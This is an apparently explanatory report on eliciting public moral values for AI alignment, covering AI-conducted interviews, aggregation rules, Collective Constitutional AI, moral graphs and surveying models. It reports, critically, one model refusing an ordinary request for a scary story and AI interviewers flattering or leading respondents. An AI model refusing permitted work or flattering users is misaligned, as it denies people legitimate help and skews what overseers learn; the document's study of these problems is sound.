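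A developer should not take people's descriptions of themselves at face value. Sixty-five per cent of participants said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of real conversations with Claude, only 47 per cent of tasks fitted that description. The samples differed, and people may rework Claude's output after the chat, but some participants may also have described their habits too favourably.

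The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), was far larger, covering interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account during one week in December 2025. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions, including "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and adapted its follow-ups. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them, some turned to life outside work. A Colombian office worker, for example, said she had used the time saved to cook with her mother.

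Classifiers built on Claude then used the transcripts to assign each person one main wish and as many concerns as applied. The most common wish, at 19 per cent, was to do better and more meaningful work, and the most common concern, at 27 per cent, was that AI is unreliable. Claude also selected quotations, and staff checked them for details that could identify anyone. The main report gives no figure for how often human readers agreed with the classifiers. In a different study, Anthropic found that people and Claude agreed in 84 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the category.

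The participants were self-selected users of one company's product, and the interviewer asked what they wanted from AI, not what they valued in life or how a model should handle a moral question. The study therefore cannot supply a population baseline. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a claim that 67 per cent of people globally viewed AI positively, changing it to 67 per cent of interviewees.

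Open questions also produce lower figures for a topic than questions that name it, because people have to think of the topic themselves. About 25 per cent of the North American interviewees raised jobs or the economy as a concern, while 64 per cent of Americans in Anthropic Public Record were worried about job losses. The difference in samples explains part of this gap, but a developer should not treat the share of people who mention a value as the share who hold it.

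### Comparing the academic platform with people and text boxes

Geiecke and Jaravel tested their interviewer more thoroughly. They asked doctoral students in sociology to grade transcripts from 1 (the worst human expert) to 5 (the best), with 3 for an average expert. The students gave each transcript two grades, one for each standard of comparison, without knowing who or what had conducted the interview.

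| Interview | Compared with experts using text chat | Compared with experts face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so differences of half a point could easily be due to chance. The graders judged the face-to-face interviews from transcripts, which leave out tone and expression. The results make it plausible that an AI interviewer can match a trained person in a text chat, but they are weaker evidence that it can match a good interviewer in the same room.

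In a large survey, the realistic alternative to an AI interview is usually an empty text box. Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned 466 Americans to describe what made their lives meaningful, either in an AI interview or in open text boxes. The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average, compared with 190 for the text-box group. Two sociologists compared 20 pairs of responses, matched by length relative to others in the same group, and found the interview more informative in 75 per cent of their judgements. People also mentioned topics in the interviews that a questionnaire might have missed. Pets came up as a major source of meaning in 17 per cent of interviews, as often as religion.

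Respondents liked the AI interview, and only 12 per cent would have preferred text boxes. For future interviews, 43 per cent wanted an AI, 19 per cent wanted a human, and the rest did not mind. Respondents gave the interview 3.58 out of 4 for how well it captured their views, but people who had filled in text boxes rated their own answers almost as high, at 3.45, so these ratings seem to be of little use for distinguishing detailed accounts from thin ones.

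The best evidence that interview answers predict later choices is a study by Chopra and Haaland, which used a different AI interview system to ask people why they do not invest in shares. Geiecke and Jaravel report that the answers predicted people's choices in a follow-up survey eight months later. These studies contain no comparable result for moral views. A developer could test for one by interviewing people about family duty and checking whether the reasons they give predict their verdicts on new cases months later.

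### Candour, detail and drop-out

People may be more candid with a machine than with a human interviewer. Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed 422 French voters in the week before the 2024 legislative election, and some said they preferred the AI because it did not judge them. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites older research in which answers to sensitive questions were less biased without a human interviewer. However, *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) describes a study in which more conversational chatbots led people to reveal more about themselves but also made them slightly more inclined to present themselves favorably. A more conversational AI interviewer may therefore restore some of the social pressure people feel with a human one.

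Guven and colleagues randomly assigned students to an AI or a human interviewer, both using the same chat window, and analysed 41 interviews about asking for help with academic work. The AI interviewer asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time and collected roughly 65 per cent more text. The answers were about equally specific, but with so few people, the study could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only people talking to the AI skipped questions. They may have felt free to refuse, or cared less about being polite to a machine. The AI interviewer, a small model running on the researchers' own computers, malfunctioned on the first day, so they discarded four interviews. *AInterviewer* (2026), which reports a pilot with the same model, cautions that the results do not show that AI can replace expert interviewers.

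In the German study, Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people to a spoken interview, a typed one or a choice between the two, but could analyse only 571. They could not match about a quarter of the participants to their survey answers, because matching depended on an identification number that people had to type in. Others did not finish, especially those assigned to speak. Spoken interviews produced about twice as many words as typed ones, 609 against 300, but most people who had a choice picked typing. In the typed interviews, answers grew shorter after about ten exchanges.

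People who finished rated the AI interview at least as highly as the questionnaire on most points, but many would prefer the questionnaire next time. These ratings leave out the people who dropped out. If people with less schooling or less patience drop out more often, weighting can correct only part of the resulting bias. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) rightly separates evidence that participants accept such interviews from the untested claim that the transcripts are as good as those from human interviewers.

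A moral survey could keep most of the benefit at less risk by asking its core questions in the ordinary way, then asking two or three follow-ups about a single case. People who quit at the follow-ups would still have answered the core questions.

### Questions that lead or flatter

A follow-up question can suggest an idea to the respondent. Vera did not mention good care homes until the interviewer brought one up. Her reply was useful, but nobody can tell whether she would have thought of the exception herself.

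The French election interviews show how this can affect the findings. Geiecke and Jaravel told the model to assess in particular how much each party's policies mattered to the voter, and whether the voter was mainly rejecting other parties. For this study they also left out the general rules against leading questions. Specific policies were the main reason for 70 per cent of left-wing voters and 92 per cent of far-right voters, and rejection of other parties came up in 73 per cent of the left-wing transcripts. These findings may well be true, but the interviewer had raised both subjects. Anthropic's planning instructions for its 1,250 interviews similarly included hypotheses about each group. A developer should keep such expectations out of the interviewer's instructions.

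Randomly assigning follow-up questions shows how much they affect answers. Suppose 400 people who want the daughter to come home are asked the neutral question "What makes you say that?", and another 400 are asked "Is that because of what children owe their parents?" If 48 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second mention duty, the second question has inflated the figure by 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. A third group could get the same plain follow-up after every answer, to test whether adaptive follow-ups are worth having. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which respondents were more satisfied with an adaptive interviewer than with fixed follow-ups, but their answers were no richer.

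An AI interviewer may also bias answers more subtly, by agreeing with the respondent. Language models tend to go along with their users, and 11 per cent of Anthropic's 81,000 interviewees raised this as a concern about AI. An interviewer that calls an answer thoughtful may encourage the respondent to say more of the same and hold back any doubts. None of these studies measured the effect. Wuttke and colleagues' respondents rated their interviewer as impartial, but people could easily mistake constant agreement for impartiality.

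Testing for this bias before the survey takes little effort. Wuttke and colleagues had team members pose as difficult respondents and recorded the interviewer's mistakes on a checklist. In a moral survey, testers could argue opposite sides of the same case, and a second model could mark every reply that praised or endorsed an answer. Researchers have to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 with instructions they had written for GPT-4o, it lost focus and asked too many follow-ups, so they kept the older model.

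### The model's moral leanings and its languages

An interviewer can be polite to everyone and still favour one side. If it accepts "she should come home" but asks everyone who says "she should stay abroad" to consider the father's loneliness, only the second group will have to defend its view. Some of them will qualify or change their answers, and the transcripts will show more support for family duty than there was at the start.

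Interviews can change what people report about themselves. In the study on meaning in life, 52 per cent of those interviewed said they could clearly pinpoint what made their lives meaningful, compared with 41 per cent of those who filled in text boxes. Participants were randomly assigned to the two formats, so the interview itself probably caused the difference. This is a benefit if the interview helped people work out what they already believed. But a biased interviewer could lead people to adopt the model's view, and these studies did not test in which direction an interviewer shifts answers to moral questions.

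The risk is greatest when a developer interviews people with the same model it plans to adjust, because the model's own leanings could be mistaken for public opinion. To check for this, the developer could have another company's model conduct a random half of the interviews, and ask everyone the original question again at the end. If answers moved towards duty with one model and towards freedom with the other, the interviewers would be the cause. The baseline should use the answer people gave before the first follow-up, and the later answer should serve only as evidence about their reasons.

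There is even less evidence about how interview quality varies across languages. Anthropic reports that 24 per cent of interviewees in sub-Saharan Africa did not feel positive about AI on balance, compared with 36 per cent in Western Europe. It suggests several explanations, such as economic conditions and the kind of person who uses Claude. The gap could also arise because Claude asks better follow-up questions, or judges tone more accurately, in some languages than in others, but the main report does not test this. Native speakers could grade a sample of transcripts in each language, and bilingual volunteers could take the interview in one of their two languages, chosen at random. If the volunteers sounded more devoted to family in one language, the developer would face the same problem as with translated questionnaires.

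### Sorting the transcripts

Thousands of transcripts are of little use until they are sorted into categories. Claude both conducted Anthropic's interviews and sorted them. Anthropic later used a Claude-based classifier on the same material to estimate how much more productive AI had made people. If a model tends to interpret every remark about work as a wish for free time, it may ask questions that encourage people to express that wish, and then interpret their answers the same way. The two errors would reinforce each other, and a check by the same model would miss both.

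The results also depend on how a category is defined. Anthropic's classifier found that 27 per cent of people mentioned unreliability when asked about their concerns. Another classifier, which searched whole interviews for signs that unreliable AI leads to bad decisions, put the figure at 37 per cent. Neither figure is wrong, but a developer would get different targets from the same conversations depending on which one they turned into weights.

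The standard way to check a model's labels is to compare them with human coding. Geiecke and Jaravel had two research assistants read 38 transcripts and mark which of 12 activities each person found meaningful. On average, the assistants' labels had a correlation of 0.75 with each other and 0.63 with the model's. The second correlation is 84 per cent of the first, but that doesn't mean the model was right 84 per cent of the time. Wuttke and colleagues had a model propose the labels and trained researchers review them. This is faster, but people who see a suggested label may accept it too readily, so at least some coders should label the transcripts before seeing the model's suggestions.

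A hand-coded sample also lets the developer correct the totals. Suppose a classifier detects 90 per cent of the transcripts that express some view but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If 5 per cent of people really express the view, the classifier will report 14 per cent. The correction is

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

which here gives (14 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 5 per cent. The two rates have to come from human coding, ideally for each language separately.

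Respondents can catch some errors. At the end of the interview, the program could show Vera a summary such as "You think the daughter should come home unless her father can get good care elsewhere" and let her change it. But people tend to approve of any sympathetic description of themselves. To check for this, the program could first show a few randomly chosen respondents a summary that leaves out the exception. If most of them accepted it, a respondent's approval of a summary would be little evidence that it was accurate.

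### The case for human interviewers

In May 2026, Cotter, De and Kumar argued in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that AI interview tools collect data without understanding people. They say a human interviewer picks up on tone and demeanour, draws on shared experience, and reflects on how their own background affects what people tell them. A language model has no background to reflect on, but they say it still isn't neutral, because it can reproduce the stereotypes in its training data and the outlook of the company that built it. They also criticise Anthropic for not disclosing the instructions behind its follow-up questions.

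Disclosure is the easiest of these problems to solve. Geiecke and Jaravel published their instructions, and Guven and colleagues used a freely available model that others can run unchanged. Researchers can also repeat an interview with a different model or prompt, whereas they cannot change a human interviewer's life history. These steps let other people look for the biases that a human interviewer would be expected to admit, though they do not make the model able to reflect.

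The critique is strongest when the goal is to understand a person's life. A developer who wants to know how many people would make an exception for good care needs narrower information, and the graders' scores suggest that an AI interviewer can collect it about as well as a human in a text chat. Some people will still hold back from a machine. Cotter and colleagues point out that someone who grew up poor may talk about debt more freely to a person with a similar past, and the same could be true of faith or a cruel parent. Assigning human interviewers to a small random part of the sample would show which subjects people avoid with the AI.

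## Combining answers that disagree

Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "A chatbot should remind users of their duty to their parents" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). If half answer 1 and half answer 6, the mean is 3.5, which is far from everyone's answer. The mean is also 3.5 if half answer 3 and half answer 4, although these people barely disagree. The standard deviation is 2.5 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but a developer who trains a model towards the mean ignores that difference.

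An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns many people's answers into one result. Even a perfectly weighted sample needs one.

### Five possible targets

Suppose the daughter with a job abroad asks a chatbot whether to come home and look after her father, and the public is evenly split on whether the chatbot should remind her of her duty. The chatbot's answer depends on the developer's target.

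| Target | What the developer aims for | What the daughter hears |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The midpoint between the two camps | A half-hearted reminder |
| Majority | The view of the larger camp | A firm reminder or none, depending on which camp is slightly larger |
| Whole distribution | The same split in the model's replies as in the public | A reminder half of the time, or one reply explaining that people disagree |
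| One profile per group | A separate target for each camp | A reminder only if the developer's system places her in the duty camp |
| Shared ground | Only what most groups accept | Questions about what her father needs, but no reminder |

The mean works well enough when answers cluster around it. The majority's view is at least one that people hold, but when opinion is almost evenly split, which view wins a survey depends on chance. If 51 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 want the reminder, the lead is well within the margin of error, so a second survey a week later could reverse the model's advice even if nobody had changed their mind.

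Matching the whole distribution is less fair than it sounds, because it gives users what they want less often than following the majority does. If 70 per cent of users want the reminder, a model that always gives it does what 70 per cent of them want, while one that gives it at random in 70 per cent of conversations does what a user wants only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The daughter could also get opposite advice by asking twice. Explaining the disagreement avoids these problems, though it may not help her much with her decision.

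Separate profiles suit communities that want different things. In a policy memo, Anthropic suggested that public input could produce models tailored to the needs of specific communities. But the developer has to decide which groups count and guess which one a user belongs to. Even when the guess is right, a devout user may want neutral advice. Each profile also averages over disagreements within its group.

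A model trained only on principles people agree on still has to answer questions they disagree about. Its earlier training will shape those answers, so leaving out a contested principle does not make the model neutral.

Alignment research gives limited help with this choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, found that most papers took an individual rather than a collective approach to values.

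### Majority support and support across groups

Suppose a public consists of a group of 800 people and a group of 200. Statement X is "A chatbot should remind users of their duty to their parents", and statement Y is "A chatbot should ask what the parent wants before it gives advice". The developer can include only one of them.

| Statement | Support in the group of 800 | Support in the group of 200 | Overall support | Product of the two shares |
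|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 20% | 68% | 0.16 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

A developer who goes by overall support picks X. One who multiplies the groups' shares picks Y, because low support in any group pulls the product down. This product is called group-aware consensus:

consensus = share who agree in group 1 × share who agree in group 2 × …

The score runs from 0, when at least one group has nobody who agrees, to 1, when everybody in every group agrees. Group size makes no difference, so the group of 200 people has as much influence on the score as the group of 800.

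Choosing Y disappoints the 400 people who do not support it, while choosing X disappoints 320. But half of those 320 belong to the small group, where they make up 80 per cent of the members. Choosing between X and Y requires a moral judgement about whether it is worse to disappoint more people or most of one group.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90 per cent of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four. Taking the nth root of the score, where n is the number of groups, would give 0.90 in both cases. Someone would still have to decide how to divide people into groups, and a small religious community that the developer counts as part of a larger group loses its protection.

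### What social choice theory settles

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. One of its oldest findings is that majorities can contradict one another. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three ways of advising the daughter.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urge her to come home | Stay neutral | Urge her to stay abroad |
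| B | Stay neutral | Urge her to stay abroad | Urge her to come home |
| C | Urge her to stay abroad | Urge her to come home | Stay neutral |

Two thirds of people prefer urging her to come home over staying neutral, and two thirds prefer staying neutral over urging her to stay abroad. But two thirds also prefer urging her to stay abroad over urging her to come home, so whatever the model does, a majority would prefer something else. If the developer puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result.

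The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever rule can avoid all such difficulties. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- it works whatever rankings people have
- it puts one option above another whenever everybody does
- its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two
- no single person always gets their way

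Group-aware consensus uses votes for and against statements rather than rankings, but it violates a condition similar to the third one. A program groups people by their votes on all the statements, so votes on one statement can change the groups and therefore the score of another statement.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a standard way of combining moral theories can violate even the unanimity condition when the weight of each theory depends on context. The proof is about theories, but varying weights can cause the same problem when combining survey answers. Suppose one group rates a cautious reply 6 and a blunt reply 5, and another group rates them 3 and 2. If the developer gives the first group 10 per cent of the weight when scoring the cautious reply and 90 per cent when scoring the blunt one, the blunt reply scores 4.7 and the cautious one 3.3, even though both groups prefer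 the cautious reply.

These results rule out a perfect method, but a developer still has to decide which condition to give up, who should count as a group, and whether strong feelings should count for more than weak ones. Klingefjord and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who concluded from Arrow's theorem that social choice needs more information than preferences alone.

### Collective Constitutional AI

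The best-known attempt to build a model on agreement across groups took place in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and a non-profit partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the recruitment company's tools did not allow matching on race.

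Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) limited participation to people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and also read news about it. In trial runs without this filter, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. The filter improved the statements but excluded people who paid little attention to AI.

Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and each person had to vote on at least 30 (or all of them, if there were fewer) before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that training could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

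Polis placed people with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map and found two opinion groups. The statements' group-aware consensus ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude, so they kept the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85 per cent support in each group. X and Y would both have scored well below that.

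Chance probably affected which statements passed. If people had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements and the two groups were equal in size, each group would have cast about 70 votes per statement. A score near the cut-off would then have a margin of error of about 0.10, and the median statement scored only 0.02 below the cut-off.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. About half of the concepts appeared in both. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour to encourage than bad behaviour to avoid.

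One drawback of the rule is that it can exclude both sides of a conflict. One rejected statement was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty and personal responsibility before collective welfare. Neither had enough agreement between the groups, so the constitution gave no guidance on a conflict much like the daughter's. "AI should not give advice" was rejected because few people supported it, even though Klingefjord and colleagues list it among the values the exercise produced.

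Many principles that passed were vague. Klingefjord and colleagues single out "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which nobody would oppose but is too general to guide a model. Once a principle had passed, its score had no further effect, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a grading model compares two possible replies to a prompt and chooses the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Those choices guide the training.

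| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Elo scores turn raters' choices between two models into points. Raters would choose a model with a 22-point lead about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues describe this difference in harmlessness as barely statistically significant, whereas Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, race and religion.

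Both models' answers to political survey questions were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives. Across the whole political spectrum, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to people's answers than the other model's were, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their politics, so a developer who judged the model by its similarity to public opinion would have marked it down for behaving as they had asked.

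A popular principle can also have effects its supporters may not have foreseen. For example, "Choose the response that is least scary" passed the cut-off, and the public model refused a user's request for a scary story about death, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story.

The experiment showed that a developer could turn public votes into a working model without obvious damage to its abilities, but none of the tests directly measured how faithfully the model followed the votes. Anthropic also said that training both models on the same prompts was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts.

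### From votes to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues object to voting on statements, averaging values and looking for cross-group agreement. They argue that all three methods fail to account for how people in different circumstances need different values, and how people's values can improve. They propose moral graph elicitation instead, in which they ask participants how their values fit together. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents this method as a replacement for votes that treat values as competing preferences.

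In a trial funded by OpenAI, 500 Americans chosen to match the population in age, sex and political affiliation each picked one of three questions put to a chatbot. The questions came from the Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent asking how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

1. *Interview.* A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider when it replied. If someone gave a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule protected, when the person had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so.
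2. *Write a card.* The chatbot summarised the answers on a value card, with a title, a short description and a list of things to pay attention to. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", listed signs of real curiosity and chances to guide someone towards their passions. Participants could ask for changes, and a program merged cards that expressed the same value.
3. *Compare.* GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
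4. *Build the graph.* When most participants agreed that the person had, the program drew an arrow from the old value to the new one and labelled it with the context, such as "when motivation is an issue".

The cards use a narrower definition of a value than usual. A value is something that people look for when they make a choice and that matters to them for more than practical reasons. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, wanting it to be open is only practical, but wanting it to be quiet enough for an intimate talk expresses a value. Of the papers reviewed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values.

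One value counts as "wiser" than another in some context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. In the parenting case, participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline because both are meant to lead to a sense of achievement and curiosity does this better. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because neither replaces the other.

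The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers found the top values using PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. If participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, the judgement about A and B also raises D's score, which wouldn't happen if the researchers only counted direct votes.

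The researchers hoped this would bring out the views of people with relevant experience. In 60 of the abortion interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 per cent of those interviews. As more judgements came in, it rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. This is only weak evidence that the method can recognise expertise, because it covers one value in one scenario.

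Participants liked the process. Eighty-nine per cent felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value was placed fairly on the graph. Seventy-five per cent said they had gained respect for other participants. The process also got better ratings than two Polis exercises that the researchers ran with 300 people each. But *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial, notes that participants rated only the process and had never used a model trained on the graph. It predicts that satisfaction will fall once the graph has consequences that some participants dislike.

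### Who decides that a value is wiser

The comparisons depend heavily on GPT-4's stories, which the researchers designed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In the story about discipline, a person worn out by routines discovers a passion for astronomy and learns for hours without effort. A story about a person who drifted between hobbies until discipline helped them finish something could be just as convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias may affect the results and that they do not know how far a persuasive story can sway people. A developer could test this by giving each version to a random half of the participants. If both halves approved of the change they read about, the arrows would reflect the storytelling.

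The arrows may also show less agreement than they seem to. *OpenAI x DFT* reports dropping only 2 of 71 possible arrows because people disagreed about the direction. This is impressive for a subject like abortion, but participants judged sympathetic stories about chatbot advice, not whether abortion is wrong. A majority still decided each arrow's direction, so the method replaces a vote on which value people prefer with a vote on which change looks like growth.

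One published interview shows how the process can filter out a conviction. A Christian woman began by calling abortion murder and ended up with a card that said ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that her card would guide only its conversations with her, and she agreed to it on the condition that it applied only to fellow Christians. But *OpenAI x DFT* states that the aim is a single model for people of every ideology and culture. The card therefore turned her belief in one true religion into a general respect for religion, which she had rejected. Her objection would also apply to a model with a separate profile for each religious group.

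The cards may also be less specific than they look. When the researchers mixed cards from a participant's own scenario with cards from the other two, participants considered cards from their own scenario suitable 38.2 per cent of the time and cards from the others 38.3 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are vague enough to suit almost any situation, which is their own criticism of public constitutions. The program had also selected cards close to each person's own value, which would help hide any difference.

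Some conflicts have no balancing value. If one side can win only when the other loses, Klingefjord and colleagues suggest training separate models or going back to a vote. In the trial, they found only one small loop, in which the arrows led back to where they started, and left it out. The method has not yet been tested on a public much more divided than one American sample.

### Current views or considered ones

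This disagreement over methods reflects a dispute about whether today's opinions are the right target. People answer surveys in a hurry and without all the facts, and they sometimes regret their answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found that 53 per cent of the papers it reviewed treated values as static, though some of those papers acknowledged that values change. A model fixed to the average of today's opinions could hold back improvements in people's thinking.

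In coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI system would set aside people's current opinions and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Nobody can observe these hypothetical wishes, so nobody can check the answer. A developer could sincerely mistake its own moral views for the ones everyone else would reach after enough thought. A survey of current views at least produces a result that other people can reproduce.

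The philosopher Iason Gabriel has a different answer, which Huang and colleagues adopt. He argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair, rather than try to program the one true moral theory. A fair process gives nobody an arbitrary advantage, and people may accept its outcome even if they disagree with it.

There is some evidence that people do think this way. A 2022 survey asked roughly 1,000 Americans, who were not nationally representative, about eight moral questions and several ways of settling moral disagreements. They disagreed sharply on the moral questions. For example, about 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral, and about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. Most people who did not think it immoral said they would not change their minds even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. More than 80 per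 cent thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a moral belief in the next ten years.

They were much more open to ways of reaching a decision. The survey asked whether a good social policy

- comes from a representative body, such as an elected government
- comes from a team of world-class experts
- maximises happiness
- has most people's consent
- has the approval of one's friends and family
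- comes from thinking about the issue for a very long time
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

On average, people agreed with all seven options and favoured democracy most. Agreement rose when they imagined a future society of wise, educated and well-meaning people, but fell when they imagined that society reaching a view opposite to their own. It fell further when the subject was abortion. Even then, agreement outweighed disagreement for every option except the approval of friends and family.

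This suggests that some people would accept a model's answer they disagreed with if they trusted how the developer reached it. But people agreed with seven methods that can contradict one another, which may partly reflect a habit of saying yes. They also expected most of the methods to lead towards their own opinions, which makes the methods easy to approve of. The survey never mentioned AI, and it is easier to accept that an imaginary society of wise people would reject your opinion than that a company rejected it because of a questionnaire.

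A developer could test this by telling respondents that a survey had gone against their view of how a chatbot should advise the daughter, then asking whether they would accept the result. The developer could randomly vary whether the result was decided by majority vote, by agreement across groups or by a panel that had heard both sides, to see whether the procedure affects acceptance.

### Mistaken majorities and rights

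A majority can be wrong even when the procedure for combining answers is fair. Majorities have supported slavery, laws against homosexuality and the exclusion of women from voting. A model trained on majority opinion at the time would have repeated these views to millions of users, with the added authority of a public mandate.

A related argument is that rights should not depend on polls, because they are most useful to people who would lose a vote. If 90 per cent of the public wanted a chatbot to discourage users from leaving their religion, a user with doubts would still have a right to honest information and a free choice.

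Requiring cross-group agreement can stop a large group from imposing a principle on a small one, but it can also block a principle that protects a minority. A group that objects to other people's equal treatment has the same power to block a statement as a group defending its own. Suppose 95 per cent of a group of 800 and 70 per cent of a group of 200 agree that a gay user should get the same relationship advice as anyone else. Overall support is 90 per cent, but the product of the two groups' rates is 0.665, below the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI.

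Supporters of surveys can reply that if the public doesn't choose the values, a company's staff will, and staff are just as fallible as a majority and harder to remove. This is a good argument against leaving everything to the company, but it doesn't follow that the public should decide everything. Democracies face the same problem and usually protect some rights from being overturned by an ordinary vote.

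A developer can do something similar by publishing a fixed, short list of protections before the survey and asking the public only about questions within those limits. The list could start from existing agreements, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic's constitution drew on. The public's version also included a principle on freedom, equal treatment and protection against discrimination. People agree less about what such rights require in a given case, so the limits would still need outside criticism and a way to change them.

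Interviews can help identify some mistakes. Suppose most people who want the daughter to come home hold that view because they wrongly believe that every care home neglects its residents. The developer could give accurate information to a random part of the sample and ask again. A majority that kept its view after learning the facts could still be wrong, but the developer would at least know that the disagreement was about values.

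## Changing the model to match the survey

Once an aggregation rule has produced a target, the developer needs to measure how far the model is from it. If the public's score for family duty is 0.8 and the model already scores 0.8, nothing needs to change. If that measurement is inaccurate, the correction will be wrong no matter how good the survey was.

### Giving a questionnaire to a model

Researchers usually paste a survey question into a prompt and ask the model for a number, either alone or after its reasons. They can have the model produce the most probable word at each step, which gives the same answer every time. Or they can have it draw words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots normally do, and repeat the question many times.

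Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested how much these choices matter. The study put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and compared their answers with the average answers in six countries. For each question, it placed the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracted the country's average from the model's and squared the difference. The gap is the mean of these squares. The last column of the table gives its square root, converted to points on a ten-point scale.

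| Comparison | Mean squared difference | Typical gap on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 | 0.9 points |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 2.4 points |
| Mistral and the United States: reasons first, random draws | 0.022 | 1.3 points |
| Mistral and the United States: number only, random draws | 0.041 | 1.8 points |
| Mistral and the United States: number only, most probable words | 0.094 | 2.8 points |
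| Mistral and the United States: reasons first, most probable words | 0.188 | 3.9 points |

Depending on the settings, the same model looks fairly close to the American public or much further from it than Germans are from Iranians. In all four models, choosing the most probable words produced answers further from American opinion than drawing words at random from the model's probabilities did. Random draws need to be repeated, and Libovický recommends at least 100 runs. Most earlier studies used one to ten.

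A model can have a small average gap from people's answers and still combine answers in unusual ways. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický measured how strongly each pair of answers went together, both among people and across repeated runs of a model, and calculated the distance between the two patterns. The patterns of different national populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Mistral's pattern was 1.62 from the American one in the setting where its average gap was smallest, because its answers went together more strongly than people's do.

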